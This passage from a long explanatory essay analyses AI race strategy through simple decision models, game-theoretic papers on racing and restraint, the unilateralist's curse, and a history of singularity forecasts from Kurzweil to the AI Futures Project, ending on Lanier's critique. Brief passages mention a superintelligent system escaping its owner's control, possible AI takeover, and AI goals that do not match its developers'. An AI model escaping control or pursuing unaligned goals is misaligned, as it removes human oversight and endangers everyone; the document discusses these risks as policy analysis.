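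In 2001 Yudkowsky had called relinquishment implausible "to the point of impossibility". Yudkowsky and colleagues still preferred Friendly AI to Joy's restrictions, but for a more modest reason: AI promised such large benefits and competitive advantages that a restrictive global treaty would be "difficult to enforce". Such a treaty may still be worth attempting, depending on the alternative. They also recommended research into international cooperation to avoid an arms race, which the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win.

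According to Timelines, the institute's official mission also changed. In 2007 it went from creating a Friendly AI to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI, and in 2010 it became developing the theory of safe AI. In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and adopted the aim of ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, which included building such an intelligence only "as necessary". Yudkowsky had once planned to move his project abroad to escape a ban on AI, but he later campaigned for an international ban.

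## When "someone else will build it" is a good reason to build

Yudkowsky planned to build AI first because he believed that others would build it whatever he did and that his own version would be safer. Even if both beliefs are true, whether building is the right choice also depends on how good a world without the technology would be and on how one more competitor affects the race.

### A simple model of the choice

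The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A well-meaning group is deciding whether to build superhuman AI, and it counts a good outcome for the world as 1 and a bad one as 0. If it abstains, others build with probability q, and the result is good with probability g. If nobody builds, the world is worth b. The value of abstaining is therefore

qg + (1 − q)b

If the group enters, somebody certainly builds. The group wins the race with probability w, and its AI turns out well with probability h. Otherwise a rival wins, and its AI turns out well with probability g. But an extra competitor makes everyone hurry, which lowers every chance of success by c. The value of entering is

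wh + (1 − w)g − c

Subtracting one from the other, entering is better only if

w(h − g) − c > (1 − q)(b − g)

The left side is the benefit of possibly replacing a rival's AI with a safer one, minus the harm from hurrying. The right side is what the world loses because the group's entry removes the chance that nobody builds it.

Suppose that the group has a 30 per cent chance of winning (w = 0.3), and that its AI would turn out well 60 per cent of the time (h = 0.6) and a rival's 40 per cent (g = 0.4). A world without the technology is worth 0.9.

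| Chance that others build (q) | Harm from hurrying (c) | Value of entering | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

In the second row the technology is inevitable, but entering is still a mistake because the group's safety advantage adds only 0.06 and the hurry subtracts 0.10. In the third row the hurry subtracts little, but a one-in-five chance that nobody builds is enough to make abstaining better. With c at 0.02, the break-even point is an 8 per cent chance that nobody builds.

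These results assume that a world without superhuman AI is better than one in which a rival builds it. Someone who expects a world without superhuman AI to destroy itself, as Yudkowsky did when he planned around nanotechnological war, will give b a low value. If b is below g, the chance that nobody builds it becomes a reason to enter.

The value of q also depends partly on other people who reason the same way. Suppose five well-meaning groups each have an independent 50 per cent chance of building, and nobody else can build. Each group sees a 94 per cent chance that at least one of the other four will build. On the numbers above, with c at 0.02, each should enter. Yet if all five agreed to stay out, nobody would build, and the world would be worth 0.9 instead of 0.44.

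The model has only two outcomes and a single decision, so it leaves out the value of a few years' delay. It assumes the group cares only about the outcome for the world, although a company also wants profits. It also assumes that the group can influence its rivals only by making them hurry, and that it cannot stop once it has entered.

### What another competitor does to the race

A group that considers itself careful can easily overlook c, the harm it does by entering the race and hurrying others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a way to think about the size of this harm. In its model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the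 highest score wins. The winning team's AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

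The calculation is short if no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its risk of disaster rises by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ/(en)

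or, if that is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Safety falls as the number of teams rises, because a team that seldom wins has little to lose by taking risks.

With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. A third team raises the risk to 33 per cent, a fifth raises it from 50 to 60 per cent, and a tenth adds only about two percentage points. In the earlier model, c would therefore be 0.33 for the third team and 0.10 for the fifth, both more than the 0.06 that the careful group expected to contribute. A late entrant to a crowded race does less harm, though it is also less likely to win. Enmity matters as much as the number of teams, since halving it cuts the risk with five teams from 60 to 20 per cent.

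Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information usually increases the danger. With the same values of μ and e, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows, so a close rival forces it to take risks. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners most. Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous, but in this second case it makes the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak team then rarely beats many others.

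The teams in this model choose once and cannot react to one another. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster appears when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. They found that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Whether information about a rival provokes a race or helps prevent one can therefore depend on whether competitors are able to respond to cheating.

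A more detailed model supports the concern about extra competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates software engineering for AI research and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. With three companies racing, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power to put into research, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison illustrates the incentives and is not a forecast.

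Gan found that adding companies makes each one race harder if the total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each company adds its own danger, the companies may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated. He also found that when one company adopts a slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. People who want to enter can fairly say that staying out by themselves achieves little, but their entry may still make the race worse.

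### Who decides to enter

The safety advantage, h − g, is the group's own estimate. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a reason to distrust such estimates even when they are sincere. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each will take it if they believe it will do good. Their estimates differ by chance, and one overoptimistic person is enough for the action to happen. Harmful actions therefore happen too often, even if nobody is selfish and the average estimate is correct. This unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

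Suppose an action has a true value of −1 and people's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person will wrongly judge the action good about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of four people will do so is about 50 per cent, and for ten people it is 82 per cent.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat followed the same reasoning as the build-first argument. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

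The curse applies most directly when nobody would otherwise build the technology. If somebody will build it anyway, a mistaken entrant doesn't cause the technology to exist, but the same selection affects who joins the race. Groups that believe they are much safer than their rivals enter, while those that believe they are only slightly safer stay out, so the entrants are likely to have overestimated their advantage.

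Bostrom and colleagues recommended a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can pool their information, defer to a majority vote, or require a higher estimate before acting. If true values vary around zero as much as the errors in people's estimates do, each person should act only when their estimate exceeds 0.54 in a group of two, or 1 in a group of four.

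The obvious objection is that much progress came from people who ignored their contemporaries. Bostrom and his co-authors conceded that history does not clearly favour their principle, a concession that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasises. But they also argued that people may remember successes better than failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent thinking so strongly that some extra boldness helped. A historical tally also cannot include an action that killed everyone, the kind of mistake that matters most here.

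The curse can also work against restraint. If a pause needs every country's consent, a single government that sincerely but wrongly believes the pause would be harmful can block it.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, showed how a state's confidence in its own AI can turn fear of AI into a reason to hurry. Two states are ready to deploy a powerful AI, and a failure would do damage D to both. If a state gives its own AI a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's a 40 per cent chance, then going first seems to avoid expected damage of 0.2D. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". If D is 10 and deployment costs 1, the premium is 2, so the state would deploy even if its AI had no other benefit. The worse it believes a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to rush. Its rival may also believe its own AI is the safer one, in which case at least one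 of them must be wrong.

### Whether rivals would rather stop

q summarises the decisions of rivals who face the same risks, though supporters of racing often treat it as a fact about the world. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examined this for the United States and China. They accepted two assumptions behind the argument for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They argued that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

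They expected three dangers. One was that a state that saw its rival about to gain such an advantage might pre-emptively attack the rival's data centres or chip factories. The racing state could avoid this risk only if its rivals had not noticed the technology's importance, if it could hide the project, or if the rivals expected to win the race themselves. But unaware rivals would give it no reason to race, a project this large would be hard to hide, and rivals who expected to win would be too close behind to leave time for safety.

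The next danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped. For the advantage to be decisive, the system would probably have to improve too quickly for other states to catch up, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Finally, whoever controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's institutions, so democracy in the United States might not survive an American victory.

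Katzke and Futerman concluded that the race is a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

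Let p be the probability that the other state will hold back. Restraint is then worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better if p is above one in nine, so inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. But this threshold is low mainly because mutual restraint is valued at 10. If it were worth only 2.5, each state would need to be at least two-thirds sure that the other would hold back.

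Katzke and Futerman also described a case in which racing looks rational. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control and ending human life. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. It therefore builds, accepting a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome to avoid a 20 per cent chance. China's project is far from inevitable here, but American hostility to Chinese dominance makes building look rational anyway. If China's project also carried a 10 per cent risk of losing control, American restraint would leave only a 2 per cent risk of extinction.

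Other recent models also find that a large enough shared risk changes the incentives to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, assumes that one of two countries will certainly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a normal pace or a faster, riskier one. Suppose that being first is worth 10 and being second 2, and that speeding up alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. Speeding up then gains it 0.2 × (10 − 2), or 1.6. If the expected harm to each country from the added danger is less than 1.6, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, a normal pace on both sides is stable, so a reckless race can be avoided even though AGI is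 certain to be built.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, gives a threshold for not building. Let W be the benefit of winning safely, D the harm of a catastrophe and p its probability. If the other side pauses, racing alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when p exceeds W/(W + D). The essay quotes Hunter Ash, a supporter of racing, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. The threshold is 50 per cent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, but it falls to 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad.

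*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a state that pauses for safety has none. When two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the paper's formulas imply that each will pause if the other does, provided a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. If the loser still gets 30 per cent of the winner's benefit, the 1.6 threshold falls to about 0.8. Restraint is harder when one state is behind, because the weaker state may race to catch up while the leader pauses. A pause in this model only makes development safer, since one of the states still wins in the end.

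Tan reached a more pessimistic conclusion about a race already under way. Both states suffer a catastrophe whoever causes it, so when a state compares going first with going second, the damage cancels out and its size doesn't affect the decision. But the damage cancels only if the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system when the state waits, so Tan has in effect set q to 1. If waiting gives some chance that nobody deploys, or that the rival deploys something safer, the size of the catastrophe matters again.

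Fudenberg and Koh found that when the danger is low, the firms in their model can only race, and when it is high, racing is no longer stable. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Both are also stable in the trust dilemma. A state convinced that its rival will race should race too, even if both states would much rather stop, so believing the inevitability claim can help make it true.

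All these results depend on what decision-makers believe about the danger. A government that considers a catastrophe very unlikely is in a prisoner's dilemma by its own estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. Abraham and colleagues acknowledged that real countries may judge the same evidence differently, whereas in their model both countries hold the same view.

### The best case for entering

A group has a good case for entering if it is much safer than its rivals, can improve their behaviour and will barely affect the pace. Suppose its AI would turn out well 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for its rivals' AI. Suppose also that its example raises its rivals' chance of success by five percentage points when they win, and that the race is already so well funded that c is only 0.01. If the group has a 30 per cent chance of winning, its safety advantage is worth 0.12 and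 its influence 0.035, which makes 0.145 after subtracting c. Entering is then better unless there is more than a 29 per cent chance that nobody would otherwise build.

Influence is the hardest of these to measure. Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival companies, soon voiced support. Amodei probably got their attention partly because he runs a leading competitor. But more than 1,300 computer scientists, who didn't have to build a powerful AI to take part, also signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

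A group can strengthen its case by promising to stop if everyone else does. The simple model assumes that entry makes it certain that somebody will build. If the group would build only when others did, its entry would leave the chance that nobody builds at 1 − q, and the value of entering would be

(1 − q)b + q[wh + (1 − w)g − c]

Entering is then better whenever w(h − g) is greater than c, no matter how likely restraint is. This test is much easier to pass, and the group in the original example passes it when c is 0.02. But the group has to keep its promise under pressure from investors who expect a return and employees who want to finish the work. Rivals also have to believe the promise, or they will treat the group as one more competitor and speed up.

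## Singularity dates read off trends and the urgency they created

Whether a group should build, abstain or try to stop others also depends on how much time it thinks is left. Several early futurists named a year, and most used the same method. They estimated how much computing the human brain does, extended the trend in the price or speed of computers, and read off the year when computers would match that estimate.

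### How Kurzweil arrived at 2023

In 2001 Kurzweil assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons, that each neuron has 1,000 connections on average, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second. Multiplying these gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He then used the formula he had fitted to twentieth-century machines to find out when $1,000 would buy that much. Taking logarithms to base ten, the year y has to satisfy

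6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11 = 16.3

so 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) is 4.55, and (y − 1900)/100 is ln 4.55 divided by ln 3.4, or 1.238. That puts y towards the end of 2023.

Kurzweil knew that other people's estimates of the brain were higher or lower than his. He replied that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move the date by relatively few years, and on his formula he was right:

| Estimate of the brain (calculations per second) | Year in which $1,000 buys it |
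|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2013 |
| 2 × 10^14 | 2017 |
| 2 × 10^16 | 2023 |
| 2 × 10^18 | 2029 |
| 10^19 | 2031 |

The lowest estimate is Hans Moravec's, and the highest is Kurzweil's, from *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, for a simulation that reproduces the important details of every neuron and connection. They differ by a factor of a million, but the resulting dates are only 18 years apart. Under the formula, computing power doubles every eleven months by 2023, so a hundredfold error, which is fewer than seven doublings, shifts the date by about six years.

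This made the dates look solid, since even a 100-fold error in Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing capacity would hardly change his forecast. But the date is very sensitive to the growth rate. According to the formula, $1,000 bought 10^9.4 calculations per second in 2000, which is 23 doublings short of his estimate for the brain. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every year, it reaches that estimate in 2023. If it doubles every two years, the date is 2046, and if it doubles every thirty months, 2057.

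Kurzweil's own later figures imply a delay. He reported only about a twentieth of the growth that his formula gives for 2005 to 2023. Making up the shortfall would take nearly six years at his revised pace of one doubling every sixteen months.

The date depends on two more assumptions. Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onwards assume that the calculations needed to imitate neurons are at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, which he estimated made the date about six years earlier. He also assumed a budget of $1,000 for the computer. In the same essay he expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010, and his method cannot be used to determine whether AI needs a computer that a laboratory can afford or one that a household can.

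### Software and the hardware date

Kurzweil called brain-level hardware "necessary but not sufficient" because it also needs software. He thought the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the brain. Researchers would slice and scan a frozen brain, and later send billions of blood-cell-sized robots through the capillaries of a living one. He expected scanners to improve exponentially too, so his software forecast also came from a trend.

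A sharper scan shows more of the brain's structure, but researchers still have to work out which details matter. Kurzweil also didn't expect the scanning robots until 2030, seven years after the hardware. Companies eventually produced capable AI by training artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data. Kurzweil had listed that route too, and expected computers to read and understand documents by themselves in the 2010s, but he thought copying the brain was more promising.

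Moravec's method had the same gap. In his 1988 book he estimated the computing power of the retina, the part of the brain scientists understood best, and scaled it up to the whole brain. This gave 10 trillion calculations per second, which he expected supercomputers to reach by about 2010. Yudkowsky retold this forecast as an imaginary conversation in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay against deriving dates from the brain. He objected that the amount of computing a brain uses is a poor guide to how much a machine of a different design would need. Moravec's defenders reply that he thought serious research could begin once hardware was cheap. He expected human-level computing for $1,000 only in the 2020s.

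### The early dates compared

Vinge gave a range of dates to allow for the software problem. He based it on the hardware trend, but expected intelligent machines to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising success within thirty years. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) kept the same range and called the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future, which leaves open the chance that a catastrophe comes first.

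In *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, an essay first written in 1996, Yudkowsky (2001) asked what happens when AIs take over the research that makes computers faster. He supposed that computer speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers are themselves computers, each doubling halves the time the next one takes. The intervals are then two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, which add up to four years, after which the speed would be infinite. This assumes that progress is limited only by how fast the researchers think, and not by the time it takes to build a chip factory or run an experiment.

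Yudkowsky combined the speed of computers at the time, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power to get a starting point of 2021, though he added that he would "like to do it sooner". The blogger Laurel Papworth, who quoted the passage in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), compared it with a joke about Elvis impersonators. Their number had supposedly grown from 170 when Elvis died to 85,000, and at that rate they would make up a third of the world's population by 2019.

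Yudkowsky's 1999 prediction of 2020 came from his judgment of the field, not from a computing trend. When someone on a mailing list asked about the date, he replied that it was how long he thought AI researchers would take "to think their way out of a cardboard box" if he was not running things.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 2010 | A supercomputer matches the brain | Retina estimate and hardware trend |
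| Vinge, 1993 | 2005–2030 | Superhuman intelligence | Hardware trend, with time for software |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | 2021 | Computers match the brain | Brain estimate and doubling time |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | 2020 | Human-level AI | Personal guess about researchers' progress |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2023 | $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing | Brain estimate and fitted formula |
| Kurzweil, later | 2029 | AI can do everything a person can | Hardware trend and expected progress in copying the brain |
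| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2045 | People's intelligence grows a billionfold | Hardware trend and total spending |

Kurzweil has repeated the last two dates most often. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects people to achieve the billionfold increase by merging with the intelligence they have created. The billionfold figure comes from the price of computing. By his formula, $1,000 buys as much computing power in 2049 as all human brains have together. Kurzweil put world spending on computing at about $1 trillion a year, which is a billion times $1,000, so a year's spending at that price buys the equivalent of a billion human races. If spending grows, the date comes earlier. The calculation treats computing power as if it were intelligence, and it depends on how much people choose to buy.

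Most of these dates fall between 2010 and 2030, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *The Trajectory to the “Technological Singularity”* compares forecasts by Vinge, Bostrom, Moravec and Kurzweil and points out that several of them use similar measures. If the shared hardware trend misleads one forecaster, it will probably mislead the others in the same direction.

Even so, the early dates have held up better than many critics expected. Kurzweil's date of 2029 looked eccentric for years, and some well-informed forecasters now consider it late. He deserves credit for that, although some independent estimates of his predictions' accuracy were much lower than the 86 per cent he gave himself in 2010. A correct date would not show that the event was inevitable, since companies may have met it by choosing to fund the work.

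### From a date to a deadline

A forecast date becomes a deadline when someone also believes that something bad will happen then and that nobody can postpone it. Vinge gave a range of dates but set no deadline, and the projects he suggested included teams of people and computers at chess tournaments. Kurzweil mostly used his dates to tell people what to expect. Yudkowsky believed both things about nanotechnology, and his writings are the clearest evidence of how a deadline affects strategy.

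Yudkowsky wrote that he used his estimated arrival dates "to spot deadlines", and he ruled out technologies that would take too long. He rejected uploading, and he rejected enhancing children's brains because he estimated that the enhanced people would not begin to contribute until 2030. Someone who expected nanotechnology in 2050 could have taken both options seriously.

Because of the deadline, he also accepted side effects. He admitted that developing a self-improving AI by 2010 could put "enormous stresses on the economy". He proposed speeding up applications that would help people adapt, such as educational AI, and not those that would cause mass unemployment. Despite the deadline, he wanted adequate funding and a plan that did not require 16-hour days, so that the staff would have some energy in reserve when something went wrong.

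The deadline's effect on his view of politics is only an inference. One of his rules was "Don't meddle", meaning that his colleagues should not get sidetracked into reforming society. He argued that the existing system was good enough to reach the singularity and that the upheaval of any radical change would probably delay it. He rejected treaties mainly because he thought nobody could enforce them. Believing that only ten years remained would have made both conclusions more attractive, but he did not derive them from the date.

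His preference for a small team has even less to do with the deadline, since the need for speed had at first made him want a whole industry. Still, his imagined schedule in *The next 100 months* (1999) shows how little public involvement he wanted. In it, his institute borrows the world's spare computing power for a day in January 2008. Its press release describes the test in technical jargon without mentioning a singularity, and the decisive change appears on a screen in one room.

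The 2010 deadline rested on expert guesses about nanotechnology, and the falling price of computing was a separate reason to hurry. None of this urgency came directly from Kurzweil's or Moravec's curves. It is hard to tell whether the published singularity dates made anyone else hurry, since people who worked quickly could also have wanted profit, fame or the benefits of the technology.

Treating a date as fixed also discards the forecaster's own uncertainty. Suppose that in 1993 somebody proposed an international institution that would take until 2013 to set up. A planner who had settled on 2010 for the singularity would reject it as useless. But if the singularity was equally likely in every year of Vinge's range, from 2005 to 2030, the institution had a 68 per cent chance of being ready in time. Yudkowsky recognised this uncertainty when he wrote that his colleagues could not count on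 finishing by 2005 or on being able to wait until 2020. But in an announcement posted on 1 January 2000, he put it more simply: "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010."

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a different reason to value slow work. He wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil saw a steady march of progress where he himself saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" that human malice and stupidity could easily undo. If he is right, continued technical progress up to a near singularity date depends partly on the institutions that such a date seems to make irrelevant.

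### A forecast that states its condition

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats its dates as provisional. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described in detail how superhuman AI might arrive. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though each thought the chance of arrival would reach 50 per cent somewhat later. They wrote two endings from roughly the same premises, one in which companies and governments race and one in which they slow down.

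In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. By the spring, Kokotajlo had nevertheless moved his forecast for AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

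In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their original method, which extrapolated the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what task length would amount to full automation, and people disagreed so much about the shape of the curve that their predictions differed vastly. Kurzweil had faced similar problems with his brain estimate and his growth rate.

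The biggest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

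Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 2^0.8 is roughly 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4 per cent.

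They then tried several ways of extending the trend. Extrapolating from how much staff said AI sped up their work gave mid-2028. A graph of how much of its research Anthropic had automated gave late 2027. When they kept only runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027, though it moved later when they also required the runs to match the slower acceleration of May 2026. The methods are not independent, because several rely on figures from the same company. METR would also not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and a speed-up of 1.3 would remove much of the reason for the new forecast.

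Lifland and colleagues forecast what will happen if nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a reader who dislikes the result has a reason to try to prevent it. Kurzweil's formula gives no such reason, because it produces the same year whatever companies and governments do.

### Whether short timelines favour haste or restraint

In 2000, Yudkowsky saw a deadline ten years away and concluded that he should build AI faster. Lifland and colleagues expected superhuman AI within about a year and concluded that it was "incredibly urgent" to pause development or slow it substantially, ideally with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their conclusions differ mainly because they expected different things to arrive. Yudkowsky thought AI would protect people from nanotechnology. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on course to make a superhuman AI researcher's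 goals match those of its developers, and that using a flawed one to build its successors would make things much worse.

If AI itself is the danger, having less time before it arrives makes delay more valuable. Suppose the necessary safety work takes five years at the present pace and dangerous AI is one year away. Researchers could finish in time by working five times as fast, which may not be possible, or others could delay the AI by four years. Doubling the pace of safety research and delaying the AI by eighteen months would also work. If the AI were ten years away, nobody would need to delay it for this purpose.

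Less time also makes delay harder to arrange. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in *Introducing plan A* that even "a nimble and competent government" would struggle to respond to a change that took only a year or two. A short deadline, such as 2027, rules out slow kinds of restraint, such as a treaty that takes five years to negotiate, but leaves fast ones available. A few companies could suspend a training run within days, and that pause could provide the time to negotiate a treaty.

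People can also do some of the slow work in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, recommends that work on new institutions start early and that governments remove the bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI. Alexander argued in *Introducing Plan A* that reacting to events would not be enough, because regulators first need to know their goal. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning when he proposed designing space stations before nanotechnology arrived. A government could draft an agreement and test inspection methods before it had the political support to use them.

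The case for haste is serious if rivals will not stop. A six-month pause matters little to a company when superhuman AI is 20 years away, but when it is one year away and a competitor is three months behind, the same pause may let the competitor take the lead. Someone who considers that competitor much more dangerous could reasonably prefer to continue. Yet winning might not keep the technology from rivals. Lifland and colleagues thought that if an American company trained a superhuman researcher soon, China would probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself.

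The forecast may also be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, "but not so far under", and said there were many sceptics. By contrast, he wrote that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, saw a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months and wanted a pause until safety and security were much better. Mowshowitz thought a plan was bad if it needed more time than 2027 allows, or if it would fail with no fallback should the crucial events come later.

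The second requirement is harder to meet with a plan based on haste. If a pause that begins in 2027 turns out to be unnecessary, developers can resume in 2028, though a year of benefits will be lost, and probably some public trust in the people who called for the pause. A company that skips safety work to beat a rival in 2027 may be unable to recall its AI when it learns that the rival was years behind.

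## Jaron Lanier's critique of "cybernetic totalism" and the replies

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier doubted the predicted dates for the singularity because he thought faster computers would not bring better software. He also argued that people who treat technology as autonomous give up responsibility for what they do with it, an objection that would hold even if the dates were right. The essay appeared on Edge, a website where scientists and technologists publish and answer one another.

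### Six beliefs and an end of the world

Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Lanier considered it a valuable way to describe the world and objected only to people who treated it as the single correct way. He called their outlook "cybernetic totalism" and listed six beliefs that belonged to it:

1. Patterns of information are the best and ultimate way to understand reality.
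2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience does not exist, or does not matter.
4. Darwin's theory, or something like it, is the best description of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed and size.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will soon overwhelm people, perhaps in about 2020. After that, being human will be either impossible or very different from anything people can now know.

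Lanier called the sixth belief an eschatology, a religious term for a doctrine about the end of the world. Many of his friends and colleagues expected a single event to end ordinary human history within their lifetimes.

Lanier thought people had to accept the first five beliefs before they could accept the sixth. If people are patterns of information, a computer can in principle do whatever a person does. If experience does not matter, nobody can object that the computer lacks it. Moore's law predicts when computers will be fast enough. Nobody knew how to write a program clever enough to design its own successors, so the fourth belief relies on the hope that such programs will evolve by themselves.

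The beliefs are less tightly connected than this suggests. A computer would not need subjective experience to outdo people at designing computers, and evolution is only one way to get software that nobody has written line by line. Someone could also hold the early beliefs and reject much of the sixth. Lanier named the philosopher Daniel Dennett among the thinkers whose worldview led to the eschatology. But according to Jacques Du Pasquier (2002), a member of the Extropians' mailing list, Dennett dismissed the hope of soon achieving physical immortality through cell repair as a foolish fantasy.

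### Why software might not keep up

The fifth belief was the one Lanier could test against his own experience. Around 1990, a program on his laptop took about an hour to index his files for searching. In 2000 he had a much faster laptop with far more storage, and the indexing took all night.

One reason is that the work often grows faster than the amount of data. Suppose a new laptop is 100 times as fast and holds 100 times as many files. If the work grows in proportion to the number of files, indexing them takes as long as before. If it grows with the number of files to the power of 1.5, there is 1,000 times as much work, and indexing that took one hour now takes ten. In some problems, each extra item doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. Parts of a computer also improve at different rates. The capacity of Lanier's hard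 disk had grown faster than the speed of the connection that carried data to and from it.

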